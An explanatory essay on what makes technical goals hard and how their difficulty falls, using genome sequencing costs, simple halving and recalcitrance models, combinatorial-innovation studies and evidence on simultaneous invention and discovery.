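# How Intermediate Technologies and Resources Determine How Hard a Technical Goal Is

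## What makes a technical goal hard, and why does its difficulty change?

The difficulty of a technical goal, such as building a nuclear weapon or putting a satellite into orbit, is the effort still needed to reach it. That effort shrinks as tools, materials and knowledge improve, including many developed without that goal in mind. Whether anyone reaches the goal by a given date also depends on how much money, labour and talent they direct at it. Governments, companies and research funders have to consider how hard a goal is when they choose whether to attempt it now, build the tools for it first, or wait.

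The human genome is an unusually well-documented case. A genome is the complete sequence of an organism's DNA, and the human one has about three billion bases, the chemical units whose order carries genetic information. The Human Genome Project, an international consortium, worked out the first human sequence between 1990 and 2003. The United States spent about $2.7 billion on the project, according to its National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). That money also paid for new sequencing methods, the genomes of flies and mice, and research on ethics. Only a small fraction went to human sequencing, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget* page. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence alone cost between $500 million and $1 billion worldwide.

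Sequencing a genome cost $562 in May 2022, the last date in the official cost series reproduced in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio). Sellers' prices have kept falling. Illumina (2025), a leading maker of sequencing machines, gave a price of about $200 in August 2025, and its competitor Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October 2026. Customers pay more if they also want the result interpreted. *Human Longevity Launches $600 Whole Genome* (Diagnostics World, 2026) reports a price of $599 for one clinical-grade product. The sellers' figures are prices, which NHGRI warns may be higher or lower than the actual cost.

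Part of the fall in cost comes from a change in the product. The Human Genome Project had no earlier human sequence to work from, and it finished its own with an error rate below one base in 100,000. A laboratory today usually reads short fragments and lines them up against the project's reference sequence. Wetterstrand and LoTempio point out that later genomes could be cheap because of the money spent on the first. Their cost series also leaves out technology development and most of the analysis. For a stricter comparison, NHGRI estimated that a second reference genome would have cost about $50 million in 2003 with that year's methods. So by the time the project ended, the original goal, at roughly the original quality, had become ten to twenty times cheaper.

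*Background technology* is everything a society can already make or do, whatever its reason for learning to do it. The *difficulty* of a goal is the least further effort needed to reach it, given the background technology of the time. If there are several routes, the difficulty is that of the easiest one, and effort already spent doesn't count. A *prerequisite technology* is a tool, material, method or piece of knowledge without which a given route does not work. A prerequisite that does not exist yet is an *intermediate technology*, and the effort of developing it is part of the difficulty. *Directed resources* are the money, labour, talent and materials that someone deliberately devotes to the goal. A goal is *reachable* when some actor could supply the effort it still requires.

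The same object can move between these categories. In 1990 a reference genome was the goal. It was an intermediate technology for the cheap route that laboratories use today, and since 2003 it has been background technology for everyone.

### Physics, prerequisites and payment

Someone who calls a technology impossible may mean that the laws of physics forbid it, that nobody yet has the tools to build it, or that nobody will pay for it. People often treat these as the same claim, although the evidence for each is different.

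Physics allows a genome to be read, since every dividing cell copies its own. It is harder to tell whether physics allows a machine that nobody has built. One approach is exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what people could build with tools that do not yet exist. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) uses Eric Drexler's term for this, "theoretical applied science", and considers it arguably the best method available, though he grants that it will not always settle the question. His example is molecular nanotechnology, or manufacturing with molecular precision. Researchers had done a good deal of such work on it without reaching a consensus that it was feasible.

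Missing prerequisites can stop a project even when it is physically possible and well funded. The sequence that the Human Genome Project consortium announced in 2003 covered 92% of the genome and had nearly 400 gaps, many of them in highly repetitive stretches of DNA. According to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* fact sheet, this was as close to complete as the sequencing technology of the time allowed. More of the same machines would not have closed the gaps. Another consortium closed them in March 2022.

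A goal can be reachable and still have no one willing to pay for it. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, whole human genomes were not a high priority between 2001 and 2011 at the sequencing centres that NHGRI funded. The centres worked on the genomes of other species, including the chicken, chimpanzee, honeybee and sea urchin. For most of those years, the official "cost per human genome" was calculated from the price of sequencing a million bases of any DNA, and few people were buying whole human genomes.

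### A simple model of falling difficulty

Suppose that a goal would cost D₀ today, and that background progress halves its difficulty every h years. After t years the difficulty is

D(t) = D₀ × 2^(−t/h)

An actor who is willing to spend a total of B reaches the goal once D(t) has fallen to B. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the wait:

t = h × log₂(D₀ / B)

If the actor multiplies the budget by k, the wait becomes h × log₂(D₀ / kB), which is shorter by

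h × log₂(k) years

The term log₂(k) is the number of doublings in k. Suppose a goal costs 16 times the available budget and its difficulty halves every ten years. Sixteen is four doublings, so the difficulty has to halve four times, which takes 40 years. With four times the budget, it has to halve only twice, which takes 20 years.

Each doubling of the budget therefore brings the date forward by the same h years, though each doubling costs more than the last. The gain is larger when background progress reduces difficulty slowly. Quadrupling the budget brings the date forward by twenty years if difficulty halves every ten years, but by only two years if it halves every year. In the second case, an actor with little money loses little by waiting.

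Genome costs allow a rough check. The halving times below follow from the costs that Wetterstrand and LoTempio tabulate.

| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost per genome at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | about 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million | $7,666 | about 5 months |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 | $562 | about 2.7 years |

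A buyer with $40 million could have afforded a genome by January 2004, and a buyer with $10 million by January 2007. Having four times the budget therefore saved three years, close to the 3.2 that the formula gives. In the second period it saved only one year, since $400,000 was enough by October 2008 and $100,000 by October 2009.

The table also shows that the halving time changed abruptly, whereas the model assumes it is constant. In January 2008 the centres moved from Sanger sequencing, the method used in the Human Genome Project, to a new generation of machines. According to NHGRI, that was also when sequencing began to far outpace Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years. The new machines were a different route to the same goal. Difficulty is the cost of the cheapest route, so it can drop steeply when a new route becomes cheaper than the old one, even if progress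 along each is smooth.

Background progress also depends on what people spend. Some NHGRI grants paid for large-scale sequencing and a separate programme paid for research towards a $1,000 genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio credit the combination with driving costs down. These were directed resources for NHGRI, but the result is background technology for a hospital that orders a genome in 2026. Money can therefore pay to reach a goal at its current difficulty or shorten the halving time, and the formula covers only the first use.

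Another problem is that the model treats D₀ as a known number, when in practice people have to estimate it. The first cost estimate for a human genome project, from discussions at the University of California in 1984 and 1985, was about $100 million over ten to twenty years. In workshops over the next year or so, estimates of the labour rose from hundreds of person-years to tens of thousands. By 1988 the National Academy of Sciences was proposing $200 million a year for fifteen years. The specialists making these estimates understood the physics and already had a basic method. Estimates of difficulty could easily be much further off for a goal with undiscovered prerequisites.

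Finally, the model does not account for steps that take the same time whatever the budget, such as growing an organism to maturity, or for goals that need several separate components to be ready at the same time.

### Effort and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a related way of thinking about difficulty. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he asks how quickly a machine about as intelligent as a human might become far more so, and he models the rate of improvement as effort divided by resistance. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes this as

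dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the level of intelligence, O is the effort that goes into raising it ("optimization power"), and R is the system's resistance to being improved ("recalcitrance"). The form of the equation isn't specific to intelligence, so I could also stand for the range of a rocket or the output of a sequencing machine.

Rearranging the equation gives O dt = R dI, so the effort spent over a short time equals the recalcitrance multiplied by the gain. Adding up this effort from the present level to the level that the goal requires gives the total, ∫ R dI, which is the difficulty of the goal along that route. Because recalcitrance at the present level reflects only the effort needed for the next small step, a goal can be very hard even when that step is easy, and rapid recent progress is weak evidence that the end is near.

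Recalcitrance can change as work on a goal progresses. Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, lists his judgements on several ways of raising intelligence. Improving public health and diet brings steeply diminishing returns, so recalcitrance rises. He expects the recalcitrance of genetic enhancement to fall as methods improve, then rise again later. He judges recalcitrance to be high for organisations as a whole, since people put a vast amount of effort into improving them and the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year.

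Benthall objects that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities, and shows that the predicted growth depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance (R). Suppose effort (O) grows in proportion to the level already reached (I), plus a fixed contribution from outside, so that O = αI + β. If recalcitrance is constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, the rate at which I increases approaches a constant, and progress is nearly linear. Benthall finds the second case quite plausible, since researchers tend to find the easier improvements first. Without independent evidence about R, the equation predicts very little. Grace marks it as true by definition, which is correct because recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by progress.

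Grace also made one informal comparison of funding and progress, in renewable energy. Government funding in the industrialised countries rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but she found "surprisingly little relationship" between funding and several measures of technological improvement, and some of the progress curves were almost straight. Background technology may have driven most of the progress, rising recalcitrance may have offset the extra money, or the money's effects may have come years later and been spread over time. Still, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about assuming that doubling the funding doubles the pace of progress.

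### The technological completion conjecture

If background technology keeps improving, a goal that is far too expensive today may one day be cheap. Bostrom generalizes this idea in his technological completion conjecture. He suggests that, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some technology could provide within physical laws and material constraints. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* entry defines the conjecture more broadly, to include all capabilities that physics allows rather than only the important basic ones.

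His reasoning is close to the halving model. Research funding can bring some capabilities sooner, but neglected ones are eventually developed too, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". In the model, any goal with a finite cost is reached in a finite time on any budget above zero.

Bostrom notes two ways the conjecture could be false, and both have a counterpart in the model. Some capability might be so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would not achieve it. In the model, its difficulty would level off above any budget people could have. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, which corresponds to a budget that stays at zero. Neither seems far-fetched, so the conjecture is probably safer as a rough expectation about most capabilities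 than as a law about all of them. Bostrom leaves room for readers who accept it only as a rough expectation.

Even if the conjecture is strictly true, it can't be used to predict when a technology will arrive. A finite wait could be ten years or ten thousand, and the conjecture includes no halving time or budget from which to calculate its length. Bostrom accepts that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time, or not as a distinct event at all.

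For the same reason, the conjecture doesn't determine the order in which goals are reached. Suppose that goal A costs 16 times its budget and halves in difficulty every ten years, while goal B costs 64 times its budget and halves every five. A takes 40 years and B takes 30, so B comes first. If A has four times the money, it takes 20 years and comes before B. The conjecture holds in both cases, since both goals are eventually reached. Bostrom compares the process to pouring sand into a box. The way someone pours it determines where the piles build up and how quickly, but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues. He adds that the consequences of having all these capabilities may depend on the order in which people develop them.

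## How do separate prerequisites combine to put a goal within reach?

Many goals need several prerequisites at once, and having most of them isn't enough, so their difficulty doesn't shrink smoothly in the way a halving time describes. Satellite navigation, for example, needs satellites, receivers and atomic clocks, and it can't give anyone a position if one of these is missing.

The view that inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones goes back at least to the sociologist William Ogburn in 1922, and the economist Brian Arthur has built a general theory on it. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) illustrates it with radio. In 1912 engineers combined the triode vacuum tube with other existing parts to make an amplifier circuit. The amplifier made it possible to build an oscillator, which generates a pure wave, and then a mixer,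 which shifts a signal from one frequency to another. With these and other standard parts, engineers could make continuous-wave transmitters and receivers, and eventually broadcast.

Patent records give a rough idea of how often inventions combine technologies. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies responsible for its novelty. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues found in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) that 77% of the patents granted between 1790 and 2010 had at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while new combinations kept pace with the number of patents. About 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had. The codes are an incomplete record of an invention's components, because examiners list only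 the technologies that bear on what is new.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for the things that could arise next, given what exists now. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, add that existing things enable the next ones without necessarily causing them. They place the Space Shuttle in the adjacent possible of the early twentieth century, when Robert Goddard was still trying to invent rocketry, but this is a loose use of the term. On a stricter reading, a design enters the adjacent possible only when all its parts exist, so the Shuttle entered it decades later.

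### The chance of having every part

Suppose that N components are possible in total and that a society has n of them, a fraction f = n/N. A certain design needs s different components. If the society's components are a random selection, the chance that they include the first one the design needs is n/N. Given that they do, the chance that they include the second is (n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying the s chances gives

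P = n/N × (n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (n − s + 1)/(N − s + 1)

When n is much larger than s, every factor is close to f, so

P ≈ f^s

| Share of components held | 2-part design | 10-part design | 20-part design |
|---|---|---|---|
| one half | 25% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| three quarters | 56% | 6% | 0.3% |
| nine tenths | 81% | 35% | 12% |
| 99 in 100 | 98% | 90% | 82% |

If a society starts with nothing and gains 1% of all components every year, then for the first 79 years it has less than a 10% chance of being able to make a given ten-part design. Twenty years later the chance is about 90%. For a two-part design, the chance passes 10% after 32 years and takes another 63 to reach 90%. Complex goals therefore stay out of reach for a long time and then become reachable quickly, even though components arrive at a steady rate.

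The formula counts a design as unmakeable whether it lacks one part or nine, but the number matters to anyone funding the work, because each missing part is an intermediate technology they would have to develop. A ten-part design lacks five parts on average when a society has half of all components, and one when it has nine tenths. If someone can afford to develop any one missing component, the chance of completing the design rises from 35% to 74% at nine tenths, but only from 0.1% to 1.1% at one half. The same directed resources therefore add far more to the chance of success once most of the background technology is in place.

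Real components vary in how hard they are to obtain, so the average can mislead. If nine of a design's ten parts each have a 99% chance of existing and the tenth has a 5% chance, the average is about 90%. The formula would then give roughly a one in three chance that all ten exist, but multiplying the actual chances gives less than one in twenty. For a goal like this, progress on the nine easy parts is almost no help in predicting when the goal will become reachable.

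Other departures from randomness make a goal easier. People who want to reach a particular goal work on its parts deliberately, so the parts are more likely to exist together than chance would suggest. A goal is also easier to reach when more than one design would achieve it. If two ten-part designs share no components and either would achieve the goal, a society with nine tenths of all components has a 58% chance of being able to make at least one.

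### How the value of a component changes

In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) applied this kind of counting to three collections of real designs: 79,258 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools. A word counts as makeable if all its different letters are available, regardless of their order or how often each appears.

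A kitchen with 127 of the 381 ingredients, a third of the total, can make only 597 of the recipes, or about 1%. The share is so small because, as the formula implies, each additional ingredient a recipe requires divides the chance that the kitchen can make it by about three.

Fink and colleagues define a component's usefulness as the number of products containing it that someone can make with the components they have, and then average this number over every possible selection of the other components. For products with s parts, average usefulness grows roughly in proportion to n^(s − 1), where n is the number of components the person has, because they already have the component itself and need only the other s − 1. Tripling n therefore multiplies the average number of two-part products they can make with that component by about 3, and the average number of eight-part products by about 3⁷,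 or 2,187.

A component that appears mostly in complex products therefore starts out less useful than one that appears in simple products, and may overtake it later. Cocoa and cayenne do this:

| | Cocoa | Cayenne |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ingredients in its recipes | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Makeable recipes with 127 ingredients | 89 | 43 |
| Forecast for 381 ingredients, from the small kitchen | 1,485 | 3,569 |
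| Actual recipes with 381 ingredients | 4,801 | 7,950 |

Such reversals are rare among letters, moderately common among ingredients and very common among software tools. As a developer acquires more tools, JavaScript and the version-control system Git rise in the rankings, while the email service SendGrid falls. The best tools for quick returns may therefore differ from the best tools for later use.

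Forecasting a reversal is harder than the cayenne example suggests. The forecast correctly ranks cayenne above cocoa, but it is too low by a factor of more than two for cayenne and more than three for cocoa. Even the ranking depends on one recipe, the only eight-ingredient recipe containing cayenne that the small kitchen can make. That recipe contributes 2,187 of the 3,569 forecast for cayenne, and without it the forecast would be 1,382, below the forecast for cocoa. The forecast depends most on complex products, and someone with few components has seen few of them.

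The growth law is a theorem about averages over random selections, so it holds for any collection of designs. The data add a measure of how strongly usefulness and complexity are related in each field. They don't include the order in which cooks or programmers acquired anything, so they can't confirm that real innovation follows the predicted path.

### Ready-made modules

Engineers rarely start from elementary parts. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) describes the Global Positioning System as a combination of atomic clocks, satellites and receivers. Those three components break down further into at least thirteen. At f = 0.9, a three-part design can be made 73% of the time and a thirteen-part design 25%. A combination becomes a module once it works reliably and people can obtain it whole, and a complex design that uses it becomes simpler. The human reference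 genome is such a module for today's sequencing laboratories.

Adding modules also has a drawback, which Fink and Teimouri illustrate with three children playing with Lego. Each child scoops the same number of pieces from a box and makes as many toys as possible. Eve has ordinary bricks. Frank has glued together pieces that often go together, such as wheels and axles, and he makes the most toys. Grace has also glued together pieces that only occasionally go together, and she makes the fewest. Many of the pieces in her scoop are modules for toys she can't finish, and she has fewer single bricks to finish the others.

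They illustrate the same trade-off with the letters a, b, c and d, which spell ten English words if letters can repeat. Suppose the pair "ad" becomes a fifth component. Someone who draws one component at random can then make 3.2 times as many words on average, and someone who draws two can make about 1.6 times as many. With three or more draws, the extra component reduces the average number of words, because the person would probably have drawn "a" and "d" anyway and the pair takes a place that another letter could have filled.

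Fink and Teimouri searched words, recipes and combination drug therapies for groups of up to five components that would be worth turning into modules. Only 9,839 of about 65 million groups increased the number of makeable products for recipes, compared with about 3% of groups for words and 44% for drug therapies. In all three fields, at least 96% of the helpful groups were already complete products. Applying the best available pair twenty times in succession multiplied the number of makeable products by between two and 28.

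They take this as support for the view that inventors build new technologies out of finished ones. But part of the result comes from the way they count. Anyone who draws a module that is a complete product has already made a product, while a fragment still needs at least one more component before it counts. This gives complete products an advantage.

The fixed size of each child's scoop also matters. A society that invents a standard wheel-and-axle unit still has its separate wheels. Too many modules are a problem when capacity is limited, such as for a firm that can stock only so many parts or a programmer who has time to learn only so many tools.

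### Why intermediate technologies need uses of their own

People may have no reason to develop a goal's components if the goal itself is still far away. Arthur and Polak studied this problem with a computer simulation of logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0s and 1s into outputs according to fixed rules. The simulation started with one primitive circuit, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step the program wired together up to twelve existing circuits at random and compared the result with a list of needed functions, such as adding two numbers or testing whether they are equal.

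The program kept a new circuit if it came closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts. It then treated the new circuit as a single component for later combinations. The program could therefore keep a circuit that was only partly right. One that Arthur and Polak call TECH-712 computed two of the three output digits needed to add a pair of two-digit binary numbers. The program later added parts to fix the remaining digit, which produced a correct adder.

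Within 250,000 steps, various runs had produced circuits that compare 4-bit numbers for equality and circuits that add them. When Arthur and Polak shortened the list of needs to those they considered useful for building adders, a circuit that adds 8-bit numbers appeared within 64,000 steps. With the broad list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder. An 8-bit adder has sixteen inputs and nine outputs, which allow more than 10^177,554 possible functions, so random wiring alone would have had practically no chance of finding the right one.

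They then removed one intermediate need from the short list, the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried digit. The program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The parts and the wiring rules were the same, but nothing in the program now favoured keeping the circuits that led towards an adder. The choice of intermediate needs also mattered. The program performed worse when Arthur and Polak replaced them with random functions of the same size.

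Progress also came in bursts, although the program tried new combinations throughout. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur describes long periods in which little happened until a key circuit appeared, followed by several others that depended on it. A full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, and 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders would follow fairly quickly. He suggests that radar might not have developed without both radio and the need for radio communication.

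The simulation is good evidence about blind search but weaker evidence about engineers, who can start from a distant goal and work backwards. Someone who wanted a 2-bit adder would realize that a full adder would help and would design one, even if nobody else had a use for it. Similarly, a sponsor can pay for an intermediate technology that has no market. Arthur and Polak did much the same when they chose a short list of needs that led towards adders, which they could do only because they already knew how adders work. When nobody knows which intermediate technologies a goal requires, progress depends more on whether those technologies happen to be useful for something else.

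### More combinations than anyone can try

People can have every part of a design without having found the design itself. The economist Weitzman (1998) argues in *Recombinant Growth* that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in people's ability to generate new ideas than in their ability to turn many possible ideas into usable ones.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a numerical example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs lead to something useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for the first few rounds, but the number of untested pairs then jumps from about 1.6 million after five rounds to 153 million after six.

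If each test costs $1 million, the entire US output of 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year, enough to test every pair in the early rounds but less than a seventh of the pairs by the sixth round. From then on, the number of possible combinations hardly matters, and progress depends on how many tests people can afford. While components are scarce, people with extra money directed at testing soon run out of combinations to test, but once combinations are plentiful, doubling the money doubles the number they can test.

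The example assumes that a constant 1% of pairs are useful. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) instead lets combinations vary in quality, with better ones being rarer. If the chance that a combination exceeds quality x is e^(−θx), where θ sets how quickly combinations become rarer as quality rises, then the best of K combinations has a quality of about (ln K)/θ. With N ingredients, each of which a combination can include or leave out, K = 2^N and the best quality is about N × (ln 2)/θ. Going from 50 ingredients to 100 multiplies the number of combinations by about a million billion, but only doubles the quality of the best one. The best quality therefore grows steadily if the number of ingredients does, because the rarity of better combinations offsets the rapid growth in their number.

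In Jones's model, researchers evaluate every recipe that a new ingredient makes possible. As the essay points out, progress would slow if they had to pay for each evaluation separately, because budgets can't grow as fast as the number of recipes. The model therefore works only if people can cheaply rule out the bad combinations.

Inventors seem to have a way, at least in part, to narrow the search among possible combinations of technologies. Youn and colleagues found that about 40% of patents reuse a combination from an earlier patent, which random search among all possible combinations would almost never do. Someone with a definite goal can narrow the search further by ignoring every combination unrelated to it. Weitzman's limit therefore constrains the growth of technology as a whole more than it constrains any one project.

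### Infinite growth and missing discoveries

Some models of combination have no such limit on testing, and they predict infinitely many inventions at a finite date. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, show how this happens. If every pair of the N existing inventions is equally likely to produce a new one, N grows at a rate

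dN/dt = μN²

where μ measures how readily pairs combine. The solution is N = 1/(μ(t_s − t)), which becomes infinite at time t_s. When they fitted a slightly more general equation to US patent counts from 1980 onwards, they obtained a t_s of 2027.

An infinite number of patents is impossible, so the equation must fail before the date at which it predicts one. Earlier patent growth also gives little reason to trust that date. Solé and colleagues found that growth was only exponential during the industrial revolution and slower than exponential for much of the period after it.

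Steel and colleagues reach a similar result with random events. In their model, every group of existing items can produce a new item, though larger groups are less likely to. In their main example, a society starts with ten items and waits nearly ten units of time for the next. With 100 items the average wait is about 0.6 units, and with 1,000 it is less than a ten-thousandth of a unit. The waits shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the number of items becomes infinite after about 242 units on average. They compare this with the history of tools, which changed very slowly for more than two million years and then multiplied. When they ran a version in which items can disappear, the society lost all its items in three of ten runs, and growth exploded in the other seven.

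The number of inventions becomes infinite because every combination can produce inventions at once and no one has to pay to try them. A limited budget, as in Weitzman's model, prevents this, and so does obsolescence. Solé and colleagues show that if inventions lose their usefulness for new combinations at a fixed exponential rate as newer ones accumulate, growth accelerates at first and then becomes linear. Growth still starts slowly and then becomes rapid in these more realistic versions, so that pattern is a safer prediction than any date for an explosion.

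A project can have every component it needs and still face much of its difficulty, because the components must also work together. An engine, for example, may exist but be too heavy or too expensive for an aircraft. MIT News describes a model by James McNerney, Jessika Trancik and colleagues in which technologies with more components, and more connections between them, improve more slowly. Some patterns of connection create bottlenecks, so improvement comes in irregular bursts.

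The models still don't fully explain where new components come from. The f^s formula takes all N components as given, and most of the other models create new components only by combining old ones. But broad combination may not be the main source of new directions. *The double-edged sword of recombination*, a study of nanotechnology patents, found that patents that opened new topics were more likely to come from searching within a narrow area, while broader combinations were associated with economic value.

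Some components depend on a discovery about nature. In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), Arthur says that new building blocks sometimes come from technologies that use newly discovered phenomena. A society can't make up for a missing discovery by accumulating other parts. Physicists did not learn until the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and before then no one could have combined known technologies into a workable plan for a nuclear weapon.

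## How soon, and how suddenly, does a capability follow its prerequisites?

A capability can appear within months of its last missing prerequisite, or many decades later. The best-known evidence for a short wait is that people often make the same invention or discovery independently at nearly the same time. Four astronomers reported sunspots in 1611, and in 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted rival telephone designs to the patent office within hours of each other. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such inventions and discoveries and argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it.

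If inventors could have built a telephone at any time in the previous century, two of them would have been unlikely to arrive at it on the same day. More probably, something both needed had recently become available. Ogburn thought the steamboat was probably inevitable, since people who had boats and steam engines were likely to combine them. He was less sure about the wheel, which people may have invented only once.

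In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The knowledge and tools are background technology, while the investigators' time is closer to a directed resource. A society could therefore have all the knowledge and tools an invention needs and still wait a long time for it because too few people are working on the problem.

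### Doubts about the lists

The number of simultaneous inventions depends on what counts as the same invention. The 1922 list includes the nebular hypothesis, the idea that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, which it credits to Kant in 1755 and Laplace in 1796. Laplace's version was more detailed, and a gap of 41 years is little evidence that an idea soon follows its prerequisites. INSEAD Knowledge describes a method for finding modern "twin" papers that report the same discovery, and some twins are more alike than others. A broad definition is reasonable for someone who only wants to know when electric light will arrive, but it makes coincidences easier to find.

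Discoveries that only one person made are another difficulty. Merton, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that the single ones need special explanation. Ogburn had already suggested that once an invention is widely known, nobody has a reason to make it again. That is fair, but it lets the theory accommodate any number of single discoveries. Critics cited in *Multiple Discovery* (2026) complain that the theory doesn't account for them.

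The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found in 1978 that a simple chance model fits the counts of double, triple and larger multiple discoveries. Suppose that each possible discovery has μ successful discoverers on average, all working independently. The chance that it has exactly k is then given by the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

If μ is 1, nobody makes the discovery 37% of the time, one person does 37%, two people do 18%, and three or more do 8%. So more than a third of the available discoveries could go unmade even in a world with many simultaneous discoveries. In the model, the ratio of double to triple discoveries is 3/μ, so the numbers of doubles and triples are enough to estimate μ and, from it, the share of discoveries that nobody made.

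That estimate assumes that every discovery has the same μ. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared the Poisson model with four collections, including Merton's and Simonton's. In all four, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than the model predicts. Li and colleagues conclude that chance is the wrong explanation and that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, although funding and infrastructure affect when they happen.

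Their result counts against a single μ, but it doesn't establish inevitability. The same long tail would appear if a few problems attracted many researchers and most attracted almost none. Their new collection also defines sameness loosely, grouping papers that displaced the same earlier work in later citations, such as the papers by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling that replaced Linus Pauling's mistaken model of DNA.

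### How often someone else would have done it

Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of examples show that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often. He reviews studies that start from a whole population of projects. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they solve, found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. For US patents between 1998 and 2014, formal disputes over who invented first imply a rate of only about 0.02%.

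These rates give a rough estimate of how soon someone else will publish an idea that one researcher abandons. If the chance is 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. At 2.5% a year, the chance that someone has published it reaches 50% after about 27 years. At 10% a year, which Clancy considers plausible for an important idea, it reaches 50% in less than seven years.

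The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but it may well rise as knowledge around the gap fills in. There is also good evidence that the chance is higher for problems that look important. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the main lines of science and technology have plenty of redundancy, while the details have little. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people are looking for them.

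The history of mathematics during the Cold War suggests how long such a gap can last. American and Soviet mathematicians started from much the same background knowledge but had limited contact. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when the barriers to contact fell and he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on similar problems.

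Independent duplication is much more common among famous inventions. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) examined about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. It found multiple plausible, apparently independent efforts for 105 of them, and multiple successes or near-successes for 72, or 38%. The rate varied little by decade or type of technology. Potter suggests that important problems attract many inventors, who converge on similar solutions because they draw on the same materials and methods.

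Some of Potter's cases are really evidence of delay. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, so the idea was obvious long before anyone had a practical machine. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, when a working one was almost certainly impossible with the available materials. Bell Laboratories came across his patent when filing its own in 1948. Several people making an idea work is much stronger evidence that the prerequisites exist than many people having the idea at once.

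### Inventions that came late

The bicycle seems to have come very late. Wheels and carpentry were thousands of years old by 1817, when the German inventor Karl von Drais built a wooden machine with two wheels in line, which the rider pushed along with his feet. Makers began attaching pedals to the front wheel in the 1860s, and the modern layout, with a chain driving the rear wheel, became a commercial success only after 1885.

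One explanation is that the parts existed but were not good enough. A comfortable and efficient bicycle needs light steel tubing, wire spokes, ball bearings, an accurate chain and rubber tyres, and manufacturers had to learn to make all of these cheaply. This explains the wait between 1817 and 1885 fairly well, but not why nobody built Drais's machine centuries earlier, since it used none of those parts. Bad roads and competition from horses may have made it unattractive, or perhaps few people had thought of balancing on two wheels.

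The main delay with penicillin came between its discovery and its use. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but he believed that the substance it produced was suitable only for surface infections. Researchers disagreed about its stability, its solubility and whether it would work as a treatment. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began studying it at Oxford about a decade later, and in 1940 they showed that injections protected infected mice. The substance was hard to purify, which explains part of the delay. But their small team made the decisive progress within about two years of starting, which suggests that much of the delay came from a lack of attention.

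A lack of money can delay a capability even after a successful demonstration. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858 and then failed. The next working cable came eight years later. The businessman Cyrus Field spent most of that time seeking support for another attempt, and the cable of 1865 broke in mid-ocean.

The American sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan estimated the usual delays in 1935, dividing the history of an invention into stages:

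| Stage | Average interval |
|---|---|
| First idea to first working machine or patent | 176 years |
| Working machine or patent to first practical use | 24 years |
| First practical use to commercial success | 14 years |
| Commercial success to important use | 12 years |

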